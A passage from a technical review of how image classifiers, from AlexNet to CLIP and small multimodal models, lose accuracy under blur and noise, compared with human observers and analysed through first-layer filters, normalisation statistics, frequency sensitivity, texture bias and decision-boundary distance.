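$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and 6.9 when all 1,000 classes have equal shares. The average was 1.18 for sharp photographs, 2.61 for a disk blur of radius 4 and 3.80 for a radius of 8. If these values use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to an even spread over about 3, 14 and 45 classes.

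Vasiljevic and colleagues also report the cross-entropy, normally the average of $-\ln p$ for the true class, as 1.21, 2.65 and 3.87. These values are only slightly above the corresponding entropies, whereas an overconfident network would have a cross-entropy well above its entropy. On average, VGG-16 was therefore about as uncertain under blur as its mistakes warranted. The researchers suggest that an application could use this uncertainty to decide when to ask the user for another photograph.

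An application that relies on low confidence to detect bad images may accept many of the worst ones. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, measured the same kind of entropy for VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Uncertainty mostly rose with distortion, but all three networks became more certain again under some of the stronger levels of random noise, and ResNet-152 also did so under strong blur. ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy picture "bottle".

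### Progress from AlexNet to ResNet

ImageNet-C lets researchers compare networks from different years on the same distorted images. ResNet-50 has a corruption error, measured as a percentage of AlexNet's error, of 80 for Gaussian noise, 75 for defocus blur and 78 for motion blur. Multiplying these percentages by AlexNet's error rates, which Hendrycks and Dietterich list, gives ResNet-50's top-1 error averaged over the five severities. Subtracting that error from 100% gives its accuracy.

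| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 11.4% | 18.0% | 21.4% |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 21.1% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 29.1% | 38.5% | 38.7% |

ResNet-50 does better than AlexNet in every column, but it loses about as many points. Noise lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 47 points and AlexNet's by 45, and motion blur lowers them by 37 and 35. Averaged over all 15 distortion types, ResNet-50's relative score is 105 against AlexNet's 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the newer networks did better on distorted images mainly because they did better on all images.

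That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points, which favours AlexNet because its clean accuracy is only 56.5 per cent, so it has fewer points to lose. Under noise, AlexNet keeps 20 per cent of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 38 per cent. Under motion blur, the shares are 38 and 51 per cent. By this measure, robustness improved considerably, though ResNet-50 still misclassifies seven in ten noisy images.

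Some networks in the same paper improved on AlexNet by the stricter measure. ResNeXt-101, a larger network related to ResNet, has a relative score of 80.1, so it loses about a fifth fewer points than AlexNet on average, and its error on clean images is only 21.0 per cent. The smaller ResNeXt-50 has a relative score of 88.6.

In a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich added minute Gaussian noise to clean pictures and checked whether each network's top prediction changed. They reported that it did about 24 per cent of the time for AlexNet and 14 per cent for ResNet-50. A changed prediction doesn't always lower accuracy, because the original may have been wrong, but such changes would make video analysis visibly unstable.

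### People with time to look

Hendrycks and Dietterich call the classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman", but they did not measure human accuracy on ImageNet-C. Three other experiments compared people with networks on blurred and noisy pictures. Their designs differ so much that a comparison of them comes before the results.

| | Dodge and Karam, 2017 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 |
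|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 online | 5 for noise, 6 for blur | 4 for blur, 90 over all experiments |
| Choices | 10 dog breeds | 16 everyday categories | 16 everyday categories |
| Viewing time | no stated limit | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Gaussian blur, $\sigma_b$ | 2 to 10 | 1 to 40 | 1 to 40 |
| Noise | Gaussian, $\sigma_n$ from 40 to 200 | uniform, on low-contrast grey images | uniform, on low-contrast grey images |
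| Networks | 3 | 3 | 52 |

The earliest study was by Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*. They chose dog breeds because these are hard to tell apart. Participants first looked through 25 clean pictures of each breed, and could look at them again during the test. Dodge and Karam excluded one person who got only 8 per cent of the clean pictures right. The rest averaged 92.9 per cent on clean pictures. The median time spent on each was 6 seconds.

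The networks matched people on clean pictures, but people did much better on distorted ones. This held even for networks that Dodge and Karam trained further on blurred or noisy images. Human accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster under noise. The range of strengths tested affects which distortion seems more harmful, but people and networks faced the same ranges, so the opposite order is a real difference between them. Dodge and Karam extended the noise to $\sigma_n=200$ because people in a preliminary test still did well at 100, slightly above ImageNet-C's strongest level.

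The procedure probably favoured people at the weaker levels of distortion. Each picture appeared first at its strongest distortion. If the participant named the breed correctly, Dodge and Karam counted all the weaker versions as correct too. If not, the picture came back later with less distortion. Someone guessing at random would therefore score 10 per cent at the strongest of the five levels but $1-0.9^5=41$ per cent at the weakest, because they would have up to five attempts.

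The networks went through the same procedure, but under heavy distortion those trained only on clean images assigned most pictures to one or two breeds. Extra attempts don't help a network that repeats the same wrong answer. An observant participant could also have worked out that a picture returned only after a mistake, and ruled out the earlier answer. This problem doesn't affect the scores at the strongest distortion level, because everyone had only one attempt there.

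### People with a fifth of a second

People given unlimited time may have an unfair advantage, because the brain sends signals back from later stages to earlier ones, while the networks in these studies process an image in one pass from input to output. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tried to limit this feedback by showing each picture for 200 milliseconds and following it immediately with a noise pattern. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The researchers collected 82,880 answers across twelve kinds of distortion.

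People were more robust than VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 on most of the distortions, and by a large margin on noise and blur. They also spread their answers almost evenly over the 16 categories even when the picture was hard to see, whereas the networks increasingly favoured a few categories as the distortion grew.

In this experiment, Geirhos and colleagues turned each photograph grey, reduced its contrast to 30 per cent, and added uniform rather than Gaussian noise, between $-w$ and $w$ on the 0 to 1 scale. For $w=0.1$ the noise has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt3=0.058$. Stretching the picture back to full contrast would multiply this by 1/0.3, giving 0.19, or 49 grey levels. Because all three colour channels share the same noise, it disturbs brightness about as much as independent noise in each channel with $\sigma_n=74$, which lies between levels 4 and 5 of ImageNet-C. People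 classified 75 per cent of these pictures correctly after seeing each one for a fifth of a second.

Accuracy at one noise level doesn't show how much more noise people tolerate than networks do. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), therefore estimated the distortion level at which each network and the average person fell to 50 per cent accuracy, by linear interpolation between the two nearest measured levels. Pictures distorted to these levels are equally hard for the networks and for people, and the ones for people are visibly noisier.

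The 2018 comparison has two weaknesses. Each participant saw only 160 pictures at each level of blur or noise, so when accuracy is near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 4 points for one person's score and about 2 points for the average of five people. Geirhos and colleagues also summed the networks' probabilities within each category, which favours large categories such as dogs, whereas their later study averages them. The change to averaging may have helped the networks a little, but it seems unlikely to account for a large margin.

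### Networks trained on larger collections

Networks had largely caught up with people by 2021. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, with 52 networks and 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers. They used 17 sets of altered images, including the same uniform noise and Gaussian blur, and this time showed the same pictures to several people. The table gives some of their results, with accuracy averaged over all 17 sets. The last column measures agreement with people's errors, and the next part explains this measure.

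| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.2 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-152x2 | 14 million | 69.4% | 0.243 |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL, ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
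| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

Noisy Student did much better than people on this average, and ViT-L also did better. The amount of training data made the largest difference. BiT-M and SWSL use fairly conventional designs, but both did far better than the same kind of network trained only on ImageNet.

The average does not show that results differed between noise and blur. The best networks exceeded human accuracy on uniform noise, which had been one of networks' worst failures three years earlier. People remained more accurate under blur, the only graded distortion in the study on which they kept their lead. The other four image sets on which people stayed ahead were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another.

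People also struggle with strong blur. Geirhos and colleagues excluded from their averages every setting at which people scored below 20 per cent, which removed Gaussian blur of $\sigma_b=15$ and above. At $\sigma_b=10$, people still scored at least 20 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian blur is 6, so on images of this size people find it hard but can still score above chance.

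"Better than people" here means better than people who saw each image for only a fifth of a second. Geirhos and colleagues say that people might be more accurate with more time, and a person checking a doubtful photograph normally takes longer. None of the three experiments tested people on motion blur. The 2025 laboratory comparison by Li and colleagues, described earlier, used newly designed distortions instead of ordinary blur and noise.

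### Whether people and networks fail on the same pictures

Two viewers can have equal accuracy and still fail on different pictures. Simple agreement is a poor test of this, because two viewers who are each right 95 per cent of the time will agree on about 90 per cent of pictures by chance. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_hp_m+(1-p_h)(1-p_m).$$

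Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that the person and the network both get right or both get wrong, and $p_h$ and $p_m$ are their accuracies. A $\kappa$ of 0 means that they agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures. If both are right 75 per cent of the time, they would agree on 62.5 per cent of pictures by chance. If they agree on 73 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.28, which is about CLIP's average, the highest of the 52 networks.

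Noisy Student, the most accurate network, has an error consistency with people of only 0.169, hardly more than AlexNet's. Accuracy is thus largely separate from agreement with people, though the relation depends on the distortion. More accurate networks made errors more like people's under blur, but not under uniform noise. Networks seem to have become good at recognizing noisy images in a way that differs from human vision.

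Dodge and Karam had examined a different kind of agreement in 2017. They compared only the mistakes, looking at which breeds people and networks confused, and found little correlation. People made too few mistakes at weak distortion for a reliable comparison, but the result also held at stronger levels. Both findings matter when a person reviews a classifier's doubtful images. The reviewer can correct many of the network's errors, but cannot easily guess from a picture's appearance whether the network will get it wrong.

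### Image-text and multimodal models

CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, ranked high in the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues. Training on captions was not enough by itself to make a network robust, since a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did poorly on most of the altered images. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, cites a later evaluation of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues, which also found that sensitivity to blur depends strongly on the design of the part that processes the image.

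Erol tested two multimodal models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about 7.6 billion parameters, which Erol stored in a compressed 4-bit format, and SmolVLM2-500M has about half a billion. Erol selected 100 images on which both models had answered correctly. When Erol applied Gaussian blur with a nominal $\sigma_b$ of 2 and asked again, each model's accuracy fell by 3 percentage points.

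This loss is much smaller than the older classifiers', but the test was also much easier. Erol used a kernel only 5 pixels wide, which cuts off the Gaussian and reduces its actual standard deviation to 1.3 pixels. That is closer to ImageNet-C's weakest Gaussian blur than to the second level, which Erol gives as the equivalent. The scoring was also lenient, because a caption counted as correct if it shared even one content word with the reference caption. A model could therefore misread much of a blurred scene and still be marked correct.

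The sample is also small. Three failures in 100 images are compatible with a true loss between about 0.6 and 8.5 points, so the equal scores don't show that the two models are equally robust. In a further comparison, Erol attributes 3 points of extra sensitivity to the 4-bit format, which would account for Qwen's entire loss, but 100 images are weak evidence for that too. Erol did not test noise or motion blur, and both models are small by 2026 standards.

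In recent tests, networks trained on very large datasets avoided much of the accuracy loss that noise caused in earlier networks, at least on 16 broad categories. Slight blur reduced the accuracy of two small multimodal models only a little. Strong blur was still a weakness of the best classifiers when Geirhos and colleagues compared them with people. Erol tested only mild blur, so those results don't show whether newer models have overcome this weakness.

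### Small specialised networks

Many classifiers in practical use are small networks for a narrow task, and these can still lose as much accuracy as earlier networks did. AgroVisNet, a specialised network from September 2026, falls from 99.6 per cent accuracy on clean images to 20.2 per cent under the strongest noise. Random guessing would score about the same if there were five classes, and less if there were more.

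High accuracy on a small task does not show that a network is robust. Roy and colleagues compared two capsule networks, which group neurons into small units, on photographs of eight kinds of object. The larger network reached 99.83 per cent accuracy on clean photographs, about 6 points more than the basic one, but was more sensitive to almost every distortion they tried. They conclude that extra depth can improve accuracy but reduce robustness.

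Input size is another possible explanation. Roy and colleagues distorted each photograph before resizing it to fit the network. The basic capsule network takes images 104 pixels wide, and the larger one takes images 256 pixels wide. Since shrinking weakens both blur and noise, the basic network may have received milder distortions. To separate the two explanations, one would have to shrink the distorted photographs to 104 pixels, enlarge them to 256, and give them to the larger network.

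## Why networks trained on clean images fail

Researchers have studied several possible causes of a network's failures on distorted images, including its first-layer filters, the statistics it stored during training, its dependence on fine detail, and how close ordinary images lie to the boundary between two classes. These causes can act together, and an experiment that supports one seldom rules out the others.

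### What happens in the first layer

A convolutional network begins by sliding a set of small filters over the image. At each position a filter multiplies the pixel values by its weights, $w$, and adds up the products. A step called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero. (Most filters also add a constant to the sum, which the calculations below leave out.)

Blurring and filtering are both convolutions, so applying them in either order gives the same result. Blur therefore multiplies the response of a filter tuned to one frequency by the blur's transfer function at that frequency. With $\sigma_b=2$, a filter tuned to a wavelength of 4 pixels loses almost all of its response, while a filter that responds to a broad patch of colour keeps nearly all of it.

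Noise adds a weighted sum of its own to each response. Because the draws are independent, the variance of that sum is

$$\sigma_n^2\|w\|^2,\qquad \|w\|^2=\sum_i w_i^2.$$

A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour has weights 1 and −1, so $\|w\|=\sqrt2$. The weakest ImageNet-C noise, with a $\sigma_n$ of 20 grey levels, adds an error with a standard deviation of 29 to this filter's output, while the typical difference between neighbours on the model row is 19. The noise adds less error to a filter that averages over more pixels. A filter that subtracts the mean of a 5 by 5 block from the mean of the next block has $\|w\|=0.28$, so the same noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 6.

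ReLU then turns part of this random error into a systematic one. On a uniform patch of sky, the subtracting filter should output zero. Noise makes half of its sums positive and half negative, and ReLU removes the negative half, so the average output becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_n\|w\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.40\,\sigma_n\|w\|,$$

or about 12 grey levels in this example. At an edge with a step of 20 grey levels, the average output rises only from 20 to 24. The difference between an edge and no edge thus shrinks from 20 to about 13. Later layers can average out the random part of the error over many positions, but the bias remains because it is positive everywhere.

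Dodge and Karam plotted the outputs of VGG-16's filters for their photograph of a Persian cat. Noise activated many filters in the first layer. By the last convolutional layer the outputs no longer looked noisy, but they differed greatly from those for the original photograph. Blur changed the first layer's outputs only slightly but the last layer's strongly. Dodge and Karam conclude that small early changes grow as they pass through the network.

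The slight change in the first layer is surprising, since a blur of $\sigma_b=2$ removes 88 per cent of the variance of neighbour differences on the model row. Filters that respond to brightness or broad colour patches may have dominated the plots. If so, the early change was small overall but large in the few filters that respond to fine edges, and it could cause errors without growing in later layers. Judging one photograph by eye is not enough to confirm this explanation.

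Zhou and colleagues used the variance of steepness in the last convolutional layer as a measure of lost detail. For an output map $F$, the steepness at each position is

$$g(m,n)=\sqrt{(F*s_x)^2(m,n)+(F*s_y)^2(m,n)},$$

where $*$ denotes convolution and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are small filters that estimate the horizontal and vertical slope. The variance fell under blur, but it stayed close to its clean value in a network fine-tuned on blurred images. They don't report it for noise, which would add steep changes of its own, so a high value need not mean that a map contains useful detail.

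They also found that fine-tuning the first three of the network's five trainable layers worked about as well as fine-tuning all five. They take this to mean that distortion mainly affects low-level information such as edges and colour. But those three layers include every convolutional layer in the network, so the result shows only that the damage can be repaired before the final layers combine the features into a decision.

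### Putting clean outputs back

Borkar and Karam asked which filters are responsible for the lost accuracy. They ran the clean and the distorted version of the same image through the network, replaced one filter's output for the distorted image with its output for the clean one, and let the remaining layers finish the classification. The gain in accuracy is the filter's "correction priority",

$$\tau(i,j)=p_{\mathrm{swp}}(i,j)-p_b,$$

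where $p_b$ is the accuracy on distorted images and $p_{\mathrm{swp}}(i,j)$ the accuracy after the swap for filter $j$ in layer $i$. They ranked every filter in this way on 5,000 images, five from each ImageNet class.

Averaged over six strengths, blur lowered AlexNet's top-1 accuracy from 56.9 to 23.1 per cent, and noise lowered it to 23.8 per cent. Replacing the outputs of the top-ranked half of the filters in any one layer with their outputs on clean images recovered much of the lost accuracy. Borkar and Karam report similar results for ResNet-18.

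In AlexNet's first layer, the filters most vulnerable to blur were mainly those that respond to edges of a certain width and direction, and most of these were insensitive to colour. The transfer function predicts this. The filters most vulnerable to noise also included colour-specific blobs, probably because a colour filter subtracts one channel from another. The noise of both channels adds up, but only a small signal is left because the channels of a photograph are usually similar.

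The swap test is weaker evidence about where the fault lies than it seems. AlexNet passes each layer's output only to the next layer, so restoring all the filters in any layer must restore the clean accuracy. Restoring half may succeed because filters overlap in what they detect, so half are enough to identify the object. Restoring a random half would show how much of the recovery depends on choosing the right filters.

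Changing the first layer during training gives more direct evidence. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, argue that ordinary first-layer filters respond erratically to high frequencies, which makes the later layers unpredictable. To smooth the first layer's outputs, they trained a network with an added penalty on the absolute differences between horizontally and vertically neighbouring values. On 100 ImageNet classes, the penalty reduced the average error on distorted images from 40.9 to 35.9 per cent, and accuracy improved on all the distortions that mainly affect high frequencies. However, the error on clean images rose from 11.8 to 14.8 per cent, and accuracy also fell on fog and reduced contrast. Noisy first-layer outputs therefore cause some of the errors, but they also contain detail that the network uses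 on clean images.

### Stored normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation rescales each filter's output $z$ to

$$\hat z=\frac{z-m}{s}$$

and then multiplies and shifts the result by learned amounts. During testing, the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ are the values stored from training, which describe clean images.

On the model row, the subtracting filter's output has a standard deviation of 19 on clean images. Gaussian blur with $\sigma_b=2$ reduces this to about 6.6, and the weakest ImageNet-C noise raises it to about 35. If the normalisation layer still divides by the stored value of 19, its output has a standard deviation of 0.35 or 1.8 instead of 1. In a network such as ResNet-50, where ReLU follows the normalisation, the first layer's stored mean is still correct under noise, but ReLU then shifts the mean, which makes the stored means of later layers wrong.

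Recomputing $m$ and $s$ on distorted images brings the standard deviation back to 1 for both blur and noise, but it doesn't undo the distortion. It amplifies whatever contrast the blur has left, and it rescales image and noise together, so noise still makes up 70 per cent of the variance.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recomputed batch-normalisation statistics separately for each distortion and severity, without changing any weights or using labels. ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its top-1 accuracy rose from 39.2 to 50.7 per cent. The error also fell in every family of ImageNet networks they tested (25 networks in total), typically by about 10 points.

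A few images are enough for most of the gain. Schneider and colleagues mix the stored mean $m_s$ with the mean $m_t$ of $n$ distorted images,

$$\bar m=\frac{N}{N+n}\,m_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,m_t,$$

and treat the variance the same way. The number $N$ sets how much weight the stored value keeps. With $N=16$, a single image lowered the corruption error to 71.4. Without the stored values, about 8 images were needed to do better than the unadapted network, and the error levelled off after 16 to 32. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, report a similar gain for ResNet-50, from 39.2 to 48.7 per cent, and say that 32 images or so are enough for a large improvement.

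In tests by Schneider and colleagues, distortion lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 36.9 points, from 76.1 per cent on clean images. Recomputing the means and variances recovered 11.5 of those points, or 31 per cent, which shows that at least some useful features survive the distortion. Schneider and colleagues conclude that changed means and variances can explain most of the loss, but these figures suggest a smaller share. They also found that the error rises with the distance between the clean and distorted statistics. This is weaker evidence than the gain from recomputing, because stronger distortion also destroys detail, so error and distance would rise together even if the changed statistics did no harm.

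The method depends on having several images with the same distortion. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the distortion types and severities together, it reduced the top-1 error only from 61.1 to 60.9 per cent. A factory camera with a dirty lens would supply suitable images, but an app that receives single photographs from many different phones would not.

Stored statistics cannot be the whole cause, because networks without batch normalisation also do badly on corrupted images. Group normalisation computes the mean and variance from each image alone, so it has no stored values that could be wrong for a corrupted image. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation still had a corruption error of 72.4, compared with 76.7 for the standard version and 62.2 for the standard version after adaptation. Schneider and colleagues suggest that such a network suffers from the same shift, but that the shift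 is harder to correct because it is not confined to a few stored numbers.

Very large training sets can make the correction unnecessary. Recomputing the statistics of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet reduced its corruption error from 66.6 to 56.7. The same design pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images started at 51.7 and hardly changed, and a larger version got slightly worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. The Instagram images may have included enough poor photographs for the stored statistics to fit distorted images too, though nobody checked this in the experiment.

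### Image-text models

The transformer versions of CLIP use layer normalisation, which also has no stored means and variances, but they still lose accuracy on distorted images. CLIP turns an image into an embedding, a vector scaled to length 1, and chooses the class whose description has the most similar embedding.

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured how distortion changes these embeddings. If $\bar z_c$ is the average embedding of class $c$ and $\bar z$ the average over all images, the variance between $C$ classes is

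$$V_{\mathrm{inter}}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\|\bar z_c-\bar z\|^2.$$

The variance within classes is the average squared distance of an image from its own class average. Both this and the variance between classes shrank as the distortion grew stronger, for all 15 types of distortion tested. Across 76 combinations of type and severity on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the variance between classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

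Their explanation is that CLIP encodes the distortion along with the object. In their model of two classes, an image has a class part of squared length $\|\mu\|^2$, irrelevant features such as the background with squared length $d_{\mathrm{irr}}$, a shift $\delta$ shared by all distorted images, and random features of squared length $d_{\mathrm{noise}}$. The shift and the random features grow with severity $s$. After scaling to length 1, the variance between classes is

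$$V_{\mathrm{inter}}=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+d_{\mathrm{irr}}+s^2\|\delta\|^2+s^2d_{\mathrm{noise}}}.$$

Suppose the four squared lengths are 20, 80, 100 and 20. The variance between classes falls from 0.20 without distortion to 0.09 at $s=1$ and 0.03 at $s=2$. The variance within classes falls from 0.80 to 0.45 and 0.28, because the embedding's total length is fixed and the shared shift takes up more of it as $s$ grows.

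However, shrinkage alone would not cause errors. If distortion reduced the similarity to every class description by the same factor, the same class would still score highest. Errors arise if the shared shift resembles some descriptions more than others, or if the random part becomes large enough to change which class scores highest. The correlation of 0.98 cannot separate these effects, because more severe distortion increases all of them.

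Bao and colleagues also tested whether increasing the variance helps. At test time, they adjusted the weights of CLIP's layer normalisation to push the class averages apart, using the network's predictions in place of the true labels. Accuracy improved on several benchmarks and for several versions of CLIP. This supports their account better than the correlation does, although changing the weights also changes the embeddings in other ways. Earlier methods that adjusted these layers needed large batches. When a batch has a few dozen images and there are 1,000 possible classes, most classes in the batch have only one image, so the class average is just that image. Bao and colleagues therefore keep running averages over all the images seen so far.

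### Sensitivity to different frequencies

Blur removes fine detail and noise obscures it, so a network that depends on fine detail should fail under both. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested whether fine detail is useful for classification by training and testing ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Networks given only high frequencies reached more than 50 per cent accuracy, even though the images looked almost empty to people. Networks given only low frequencies, which left simple blobs of colour, reached more than 30 per cent. Training on clean images does not penalise a network for using either kind of information.

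They then mapped a network's sensitivity by adding a single wave of fixed strength to every image and recording the error rate, one frequency and direction at a time. On ImageNet the wave had a root-mean-square size of about 18 grey levels in each colour channel, slightly less than the weakest ImageNet-C noise. An ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some waves cut its accuracy to below 30 per cent even though people could still recognise the objects easily. The ImageNet map covers only frequencies up to about 0.14 cycles per pixel along rows and columns, where waves are about 7 pixels long, so the sensitivity is not confined to the finest detail.

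Training on noisy images made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and more sensitive to the very lowest. Yin and colleagues compared it with networks whose input passed through a filter in both training and testing. A low-pass filter removed the high frequencies, and a high-pass filter removed the low ones. The table gives top-1 accuracy, averaged over the five severities for the distorted images.

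| Test images | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

The low-pass filter improved accuracy on blur by 8 points and on noise by 4, without any blurred or noisy training images. The network had learned to classify images without the detail that blur removes. It did much worse on fog and reduced contrast, as did the noise-trained network, while the high-pass filter had the opposite effect on every distortion in the table. Yin and colleagues attribute these results to the frequencies each distortion changes most. Noise and blur mainly affect high frequencies, relative to the spectrum of a photograph, and fog and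 reduced contrast mainly affect low ones.

This explanation fits noise and blur better than it fits contrast. Reducing the contrast weakens all frequencies by the same factor, and most of the change is at low frequencies only because photographs have most of their power there. Noise training may harm performance on low-contrast pictures for another reason. Noise makes faint differences between pixels unreliable, so the network may learn to ignore them, but in a low-contrast picture all differences are faint.

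Yin and colleagues found an exception themselves. They trained a network on random noise with the same power spectrum as fog and expected it to do better on fog, but its accuracy on the strongest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent on CIFAR-10. Matching the spectrum was not enough, because fog differs in other ways from random noise with the same spectrum.

On CIFAR-10, noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 72.7 to 79.1 per cent but lowered it under motion blur from 80.8 to 77.2. Both blurs remove high frequencies. For small images, the benchmark's motion blur spreads up to 2.5 times as far along its line as the strongest Gaussian blur, so it also weakens coarser structure. The noise-trained network depends more on that structure, which would explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

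A sensitivity map measures how much adding a wave disturbs the network, whereas blur removes waves. A network could be highly sensitive to a pattern it never needs for recognition.

### Texture and shape

Dodge and Karam suggested in 2016 that blur harms networks by removing texture, such as fur or wood grain. In 2019 Geirhos and several colleagues tested how much networks depend on texture with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a boat with the texture of a chair. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score,

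$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\mathrm{shape}}}{N_{\mathrm{shape}}+N_{\mathrm{texture}}},$$

where the two counts are the answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither don't count, so a network with 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 others has a shape bias of 25 per cent. People mostly chose the shape and ImageNet networks mostly chose the texture. Training on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings raised both the shape bias and the accuracy on distorted images, and many researchers concluded that the first caused the second.

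In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects. They trained networks on 20 ImageNet classes, adding either repainted photographs or edge maps, which are line drawings without texture. On 400 images whose shape and texture conflicted, the ordinary network chose the shape 63 times, the network trained on repainted photographs 144 times and the one trained on edge maps 155 times. But only training on the repainted photographs considerably improved performance under distortions such as Gaussian blur.

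The most robust networks were trained on a blend of ordinary photographs and repainted edge maps. They had a much lower shape bias than networks trained on the repainted edge maps alone. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety in the training images produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. In another experiment, they trained only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers on distorted images, and this alone helped considerably. They take this to mean that an ordinary network has robust features but gives them little weight.

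The test with conflicting images has problems of its own. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture often covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more area than the shape. The texture also includes colours and pieces of outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* likewise shows images in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

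Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured what fraction of its original accuracy a network kept. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. They removed shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid disrupts an object's overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts its parts. They also tested 20 people on the same images, showing each image for a fifth of a second.

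A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 83 per cent with the 3 by 3 grid, but only 28 per cent with the 6 by 6 grid, where people kept 76 per cent. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel, and not on texture. Newer training methods reduce this dependence. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62 per cent with the 6 by 6 grid, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65 per cent.

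The figure of 80 per cent probably understates the role of texture. At a setting close to the one in the experiment, the bilateral filter left about half of the image's high-frequency energy. Most of the test images were also the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and such images are likely to be classified correctly even after losing some detail. The result casts doubt on a strong preference for texture, but it doesn't show that texture is unimportant.

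Gaussian blur with $\sigma_b=2$ left 31 per cent of the high-frequency energy in the images. It also reduced the match between the edges of the blurred and original images to 58 per cent by one measure, compared with 86 per cent for the bilateral filter. Gaussian blur therefore damages both texture and local shape, so one cannot tell from a network's failure on blurred images which of the two it was using.

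### Distance to the decision boundary

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* relates the error rate in Gaussian noise to the distance between an image and the nearest region where the classifier is wrong.

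Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance $d$ from the image. Noise moves the image in all directions, but only the movement straight towards the boundary matters. White noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction, so the error rate is the probability that a single Gaussian number exceeds $d$:

$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac d\sigma\right),\qquad\text{or}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

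where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. For an error rate of 1 per cent at $\sigma=0.1$ on the 0 to 1 scale, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.33$ and the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise itself is much longer. Its typical length is

$$0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx39,$$

or about 167 times the distance to the boundary. The image survives 99 per cent of the noise draws because nearly all of that length points in harmless directions.

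A distance of 0.23, spread evenly over all the values in an image, would change each by about 0.15 grey levels. Someone who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change that nobody would see, even though random noise of 26 grey levels rarely causes one. This is why the paper argues that adversarial examples need no special explanation once a network makes mistakes in noise.

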